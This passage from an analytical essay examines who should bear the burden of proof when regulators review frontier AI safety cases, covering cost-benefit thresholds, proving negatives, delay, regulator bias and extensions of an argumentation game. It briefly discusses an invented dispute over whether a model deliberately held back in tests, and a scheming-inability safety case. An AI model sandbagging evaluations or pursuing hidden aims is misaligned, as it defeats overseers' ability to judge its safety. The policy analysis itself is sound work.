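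These duties would bring regulators closer to what some rules already require of companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 European Commission framework that requires developers to report their reasons for going ahead with deployment. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators explain individual decisions, submit to audits or publish guidance on how they review safety cases, because otherwise outsiders may be unable to tell whether regulators review the cases properly.

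### Who should have the burden for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues give two main reasons for making developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe. Developers know more about their systems, and know it earlier, and some of what they know is hard to convey even under a duty to share information. The possible harm may also be large enough to justify a demanding procedure.

These reasons support different rules. The developer's knowledge is mainly a reason to give it the burden of production. It trained the model, designed the tests and can run more of them, so if it says nothing about an obvious weakness, the regulator has reason to be suspicious. But this reasoning does not apply to every issue. For example, a challenger can find a counterexample in the history of software accidents as easily as the developer can.

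The size of the harm bears on the burden of persuasion and the standard. Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe, *H* the harm from deploying an unsafe model and *L* the loss from holding back a safe one. Deployment is better on average if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* < *L* / (*L* + *H*).

Suppose that holding back a safe model for three months would cost 3 billion dollars, and that deploying an unsafe one would cause 300 billion dollars of harm. The regulator should then allow deployment only if *p* is below about 1%. If one more month of testing would show whether the model is safe, at a cost of only 1 billion dollars, the regulator can demand more certainty and should allow deployment without that test only if *p* is below about 0.3%.

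With such numbers, a tie should clearly count against the developer. But the numbers are disputed. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree considerably about the risks of frontier AI, although they find it hard to rule out that future systems will be very dangerous. Someone therefore has to show that a system belongs in the high-risk group before the strict rule applies to it. ARI's blueprint avoids much of this argument by using facts that are easier to check. It covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

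#### The difficulty of proving a negative

Critics of a strict burden on developers object that nobody can prove an AI system will never cause a disaster, so the rule would amount to a ban. The problem is serious for the sample objective of one in ten million per year, because establishing it from experience alone with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster, added up across all copies of the system. Tests of dangerous abilities reduce the need for such experience, but only if failing them shows that the system lacks the ability.

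Feakins and colleagues think the usual approach to frontier safety cases makes the problem worse. In their view, developers present a system as safe because they looked for problems just before deployment and could not find any. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they pass tests. A developer could similarly try to prove a positive claim, that its choices about training data, training methods and system design make a dangerous ability or tendency less likely.

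Engineers can usually explain why a part will withstand a given load, but Buhl and colleagues note that nobody understands the inner mechanisms of frontier AI systems in this way. So a careful training process may support an AI system's safety case less strongly than a careful design supports an engine's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all.

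It also helps to separate narrow negatives from unlimited ones. Courts often require a party to prove a narrow negative, as when a doctor has to show that she was not negligent. "The model did not hold back in these tests" is also narrow, because particular experiments can provide evidence about it. "There is no way the model could cause severe harm" is unlimited, because the developer could always have overlooked something. A fair rule could require the challenger to describe a specific route to harm and give some evidence that it is realistic. The developer would then have to persuade the regulator that this route is closed.

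Under this rule, a danger that no challenger thinks of would go unreviewed unless the regulator or its staff looked for it. The developer should therefore still have to describe its search for possible dangers and show that the search was thorough, which is a claim about its work rather than about every possible future.

#### The cost of delay

Wrongly refusing a model also does harm, though the harm is harder to see than an accident. The House of Commons committee cites estimates that AI could raise British output by up to 38 billion pounds a year. That figure covers AI as a whole, so a few months' delay to one model would cost a small part of it. The loss could still be large if, for instance, the model would have sped up medical research or found security flaws before criminals did.

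Delay may also change who leads in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful systems first. As head of Anthropic, Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But he also wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and thinks development should slow enough to be safe. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already called in June for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

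Mandatory testing is compatible with either allocation of the burden of persuasion, since it requires the developer to produce evidence but leaves open who wins if the results are unclear. The worry about rivals is an argument against long delays and rules that bind only some developers. A regulator can partly address this worry by setting deadlines and applying the same burdens to every developer under its authority, but it cannot bind developers abroad.

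How easily the decision can be reversed also matters. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw access when new evidence of danger appears, but not after publishing the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run a copy. A tie could therefore reasonably lead to a limited release if the developer keeps the weights, and to a refusal if it plans to publish them.

#### Dividing the burden

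Some proposals already divide the burden, though not always clearly. In ARI's blueprint, the government can order an emergency halt that takes effect at once. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, and the court needs substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. But if the dispute is about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should stop until someone resolves it. The developer then has to wait, which makes sense if the doubt is serious. Unless whoever raises the doubt has a burden of production, though, a bare objection might be enough to stop a release.

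Anthropic has drafted a bill of its own. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that it would let the government block a model that risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars in damage. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the block and that the risk would have to be imminent. Neely, a consultant on AI governance, expects the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" to matter more than the casualty and damage thresholds. The full draft is not public, but under the ordinary rule that whoever seeks an order has to justify it, the government would bear the burden. If the evidence were tied, as it was over the tests, the model could be released.

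For the invented dispute, the arguments on both sides seem to favour this division:

| Issue | Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a route to severe harm without stealth? | challenger, by describing a realistic one | developer, that it is closed |
| Did the model fail the tests? | developer | developer |
| Did the model hold back? | challenger, by giving some sign of it | developer, that it did not |
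| Must the internal study stay secret? | developer | developer |

Someone with access to published results can meet the challenger's burdens, which still screen out objections that would apply to any model. The developer has the burden of persuasion on the tests because it can improve them. A challenger can't rerun the training experiment, so putting that burden on the challenger would reward a developer for running weak tests. The burdens assigned in the table depend on challengers having some access to test transcripts. If the developer kept all the transcripts secret, it should have to produce evidence on the third issue as well.

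### Where a regulator differs from a judge

A judge who faces a tie usually has to decide on the evidence the parties have brought, but a regulator can often investigate for itself. In the invented dispute, the regulator could hire an independent laboratory to repeat the training experiment, and the burden of persuasion would matter only if the new result left the question open.

The game does not allow for this, since the adjudicator can argue only after the adversaries have finished, and they cannot reply. The regulator's own results would arrive too late for anyone to criticise them. The model can be extended to let the regulator's testers present evidence in the argumentation phase and both sides reply to it. The turn would still go to whichever party was losing after the new evidence.

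The harder problem is that the regulator would then weigh its own evidence. One answer is to separate the testers from the people who decide, as American nuclear licensing does. Britain has a respected public tester, the AI Security Institute, but no regulator for it to report to. The House of Commons committee points out that nothing guarantees action if the institute's assessment differs from a company's. In ARI's blueprint, the government both examines developers and imposes every binding consequence, so it would have to separate the two roles internally.

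#### Conditions

Regulators also attach conditions, such as a limit on who may use a model or a duty to monitor it, but Prakken's game decides only whether a single opening claim is in or out. A developer who withdraws "safe to deploy" to defend "safe to deploy with monitoring" loses at once, because the game ends when a party gives up its main claim.

An extension can handle conditions that someone proposes in advance. The developer could open with several claims, for example that the model is safe for the public, for approved companies, and for its own staff. The regulator would allow the widest use whose claim is in. Each claim would have its own tree, and the trees would share many arguments but could have different results. For example, two engineers may be able to check every change when only the developer's staff use the model, but not when a million customers do.

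The model does not work if the regulator has to design the conditions itself. There are too many combinations of limits, safeguards and expiry dates to argue about each one, and choosing the best combination is closer to planning or negotiation than to adjudication. The parties can still use the game to test the package the regulator chooses, if they get a chance to attack it before it becomes final.

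#### Several challengers

If several challengers all want the regulator to refuse deployment, one can treat them as a single side with many speakers, but the rules on concessions then need to change. In the game, an adversary who concedes a premise settles it for good. Under that rule, a developer could settle a premise by persuading only the least demanding challenger to concede it. A concession should therefore bind only the challenger who makes it, and a premise should count as settled only when all the challengers accept it.

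Challengers with different aims are harder to handle. Suppose a security group says that criminals could misuse the model, and the developer answers that it records and reviews every conversation. A privacy group then attacks the recording. The logic of conflicting arguments can represent this because it depends only on which arguments defeat which, not on who made them. But the game gives the turn to "the party who is behind", and here two parties who disagree with each other may both be behind. The privacy group may also not oppose deployment but want a different condition on it, so the dispute needs several claims as well as several parties.

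Adding challengers does not guarantee that someone will raise every problem. DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, misalignment and AI research by AI separately, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that this approach leaves out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that also has aims of its own. Challengers who each specialise in one kind of risk could miss the same combinations. A regulator that notices a missed combination should reopen the argument so that the developer can respond, rather than add the point to its decision.

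#### A regulator that is not neutral

The game assumes a neutral adjudicator, but none of its rules ensures neutrality. Buhl and colleagues warn that reviewing safety cases involves subjective judgements, which leave room for undue favours, and that regulators may come to depend on the industry for knowledge of safety practices.

Bias can also come from politics or money. Bullock doubts that the US Commerce Department would make oversight a priority under a secretary who has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. He also expects auditors under an Illinois law to compete to cause AI companies the least trouble, because the companies pay them. He thinks the law's auditing rules are well designed but that the state lacks the capacity to run such a complex programme. Officials may also be biased towards caution if they expect more blame for an accident they allowed than for a benefit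 they prevented.

Written reasons make a biased decision easier to detect, and an appeal puts the dispute before someone else. Both fit the model, because Prakken treats an appeal as a new dialogue with its own adjudicator. But an appeal helps only if the new adjudicator is independent and can re-examine the weighing of the evidence. If the appeal court defers to the regulator's judgement on technical matters, it will usually uphold the declaration "I find the training experiment more convincing".

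When a regulator has already taken a side, the model fits better if the regulator stops being the adjudicator. Anthropic's draft bill and ARI's emergency procedure both send the government to court to argue against the developer before a judge, which makes the three roles clear again. But the party asking for an order normally has to prove its case, so this solution to bias also shifts the burden of persuasion from the developer to the government. A statute could keep that burden on the developer by requiring the government to produce credible evidence of danger and then requiring the developer to persuade the judge that its AI model is safe.
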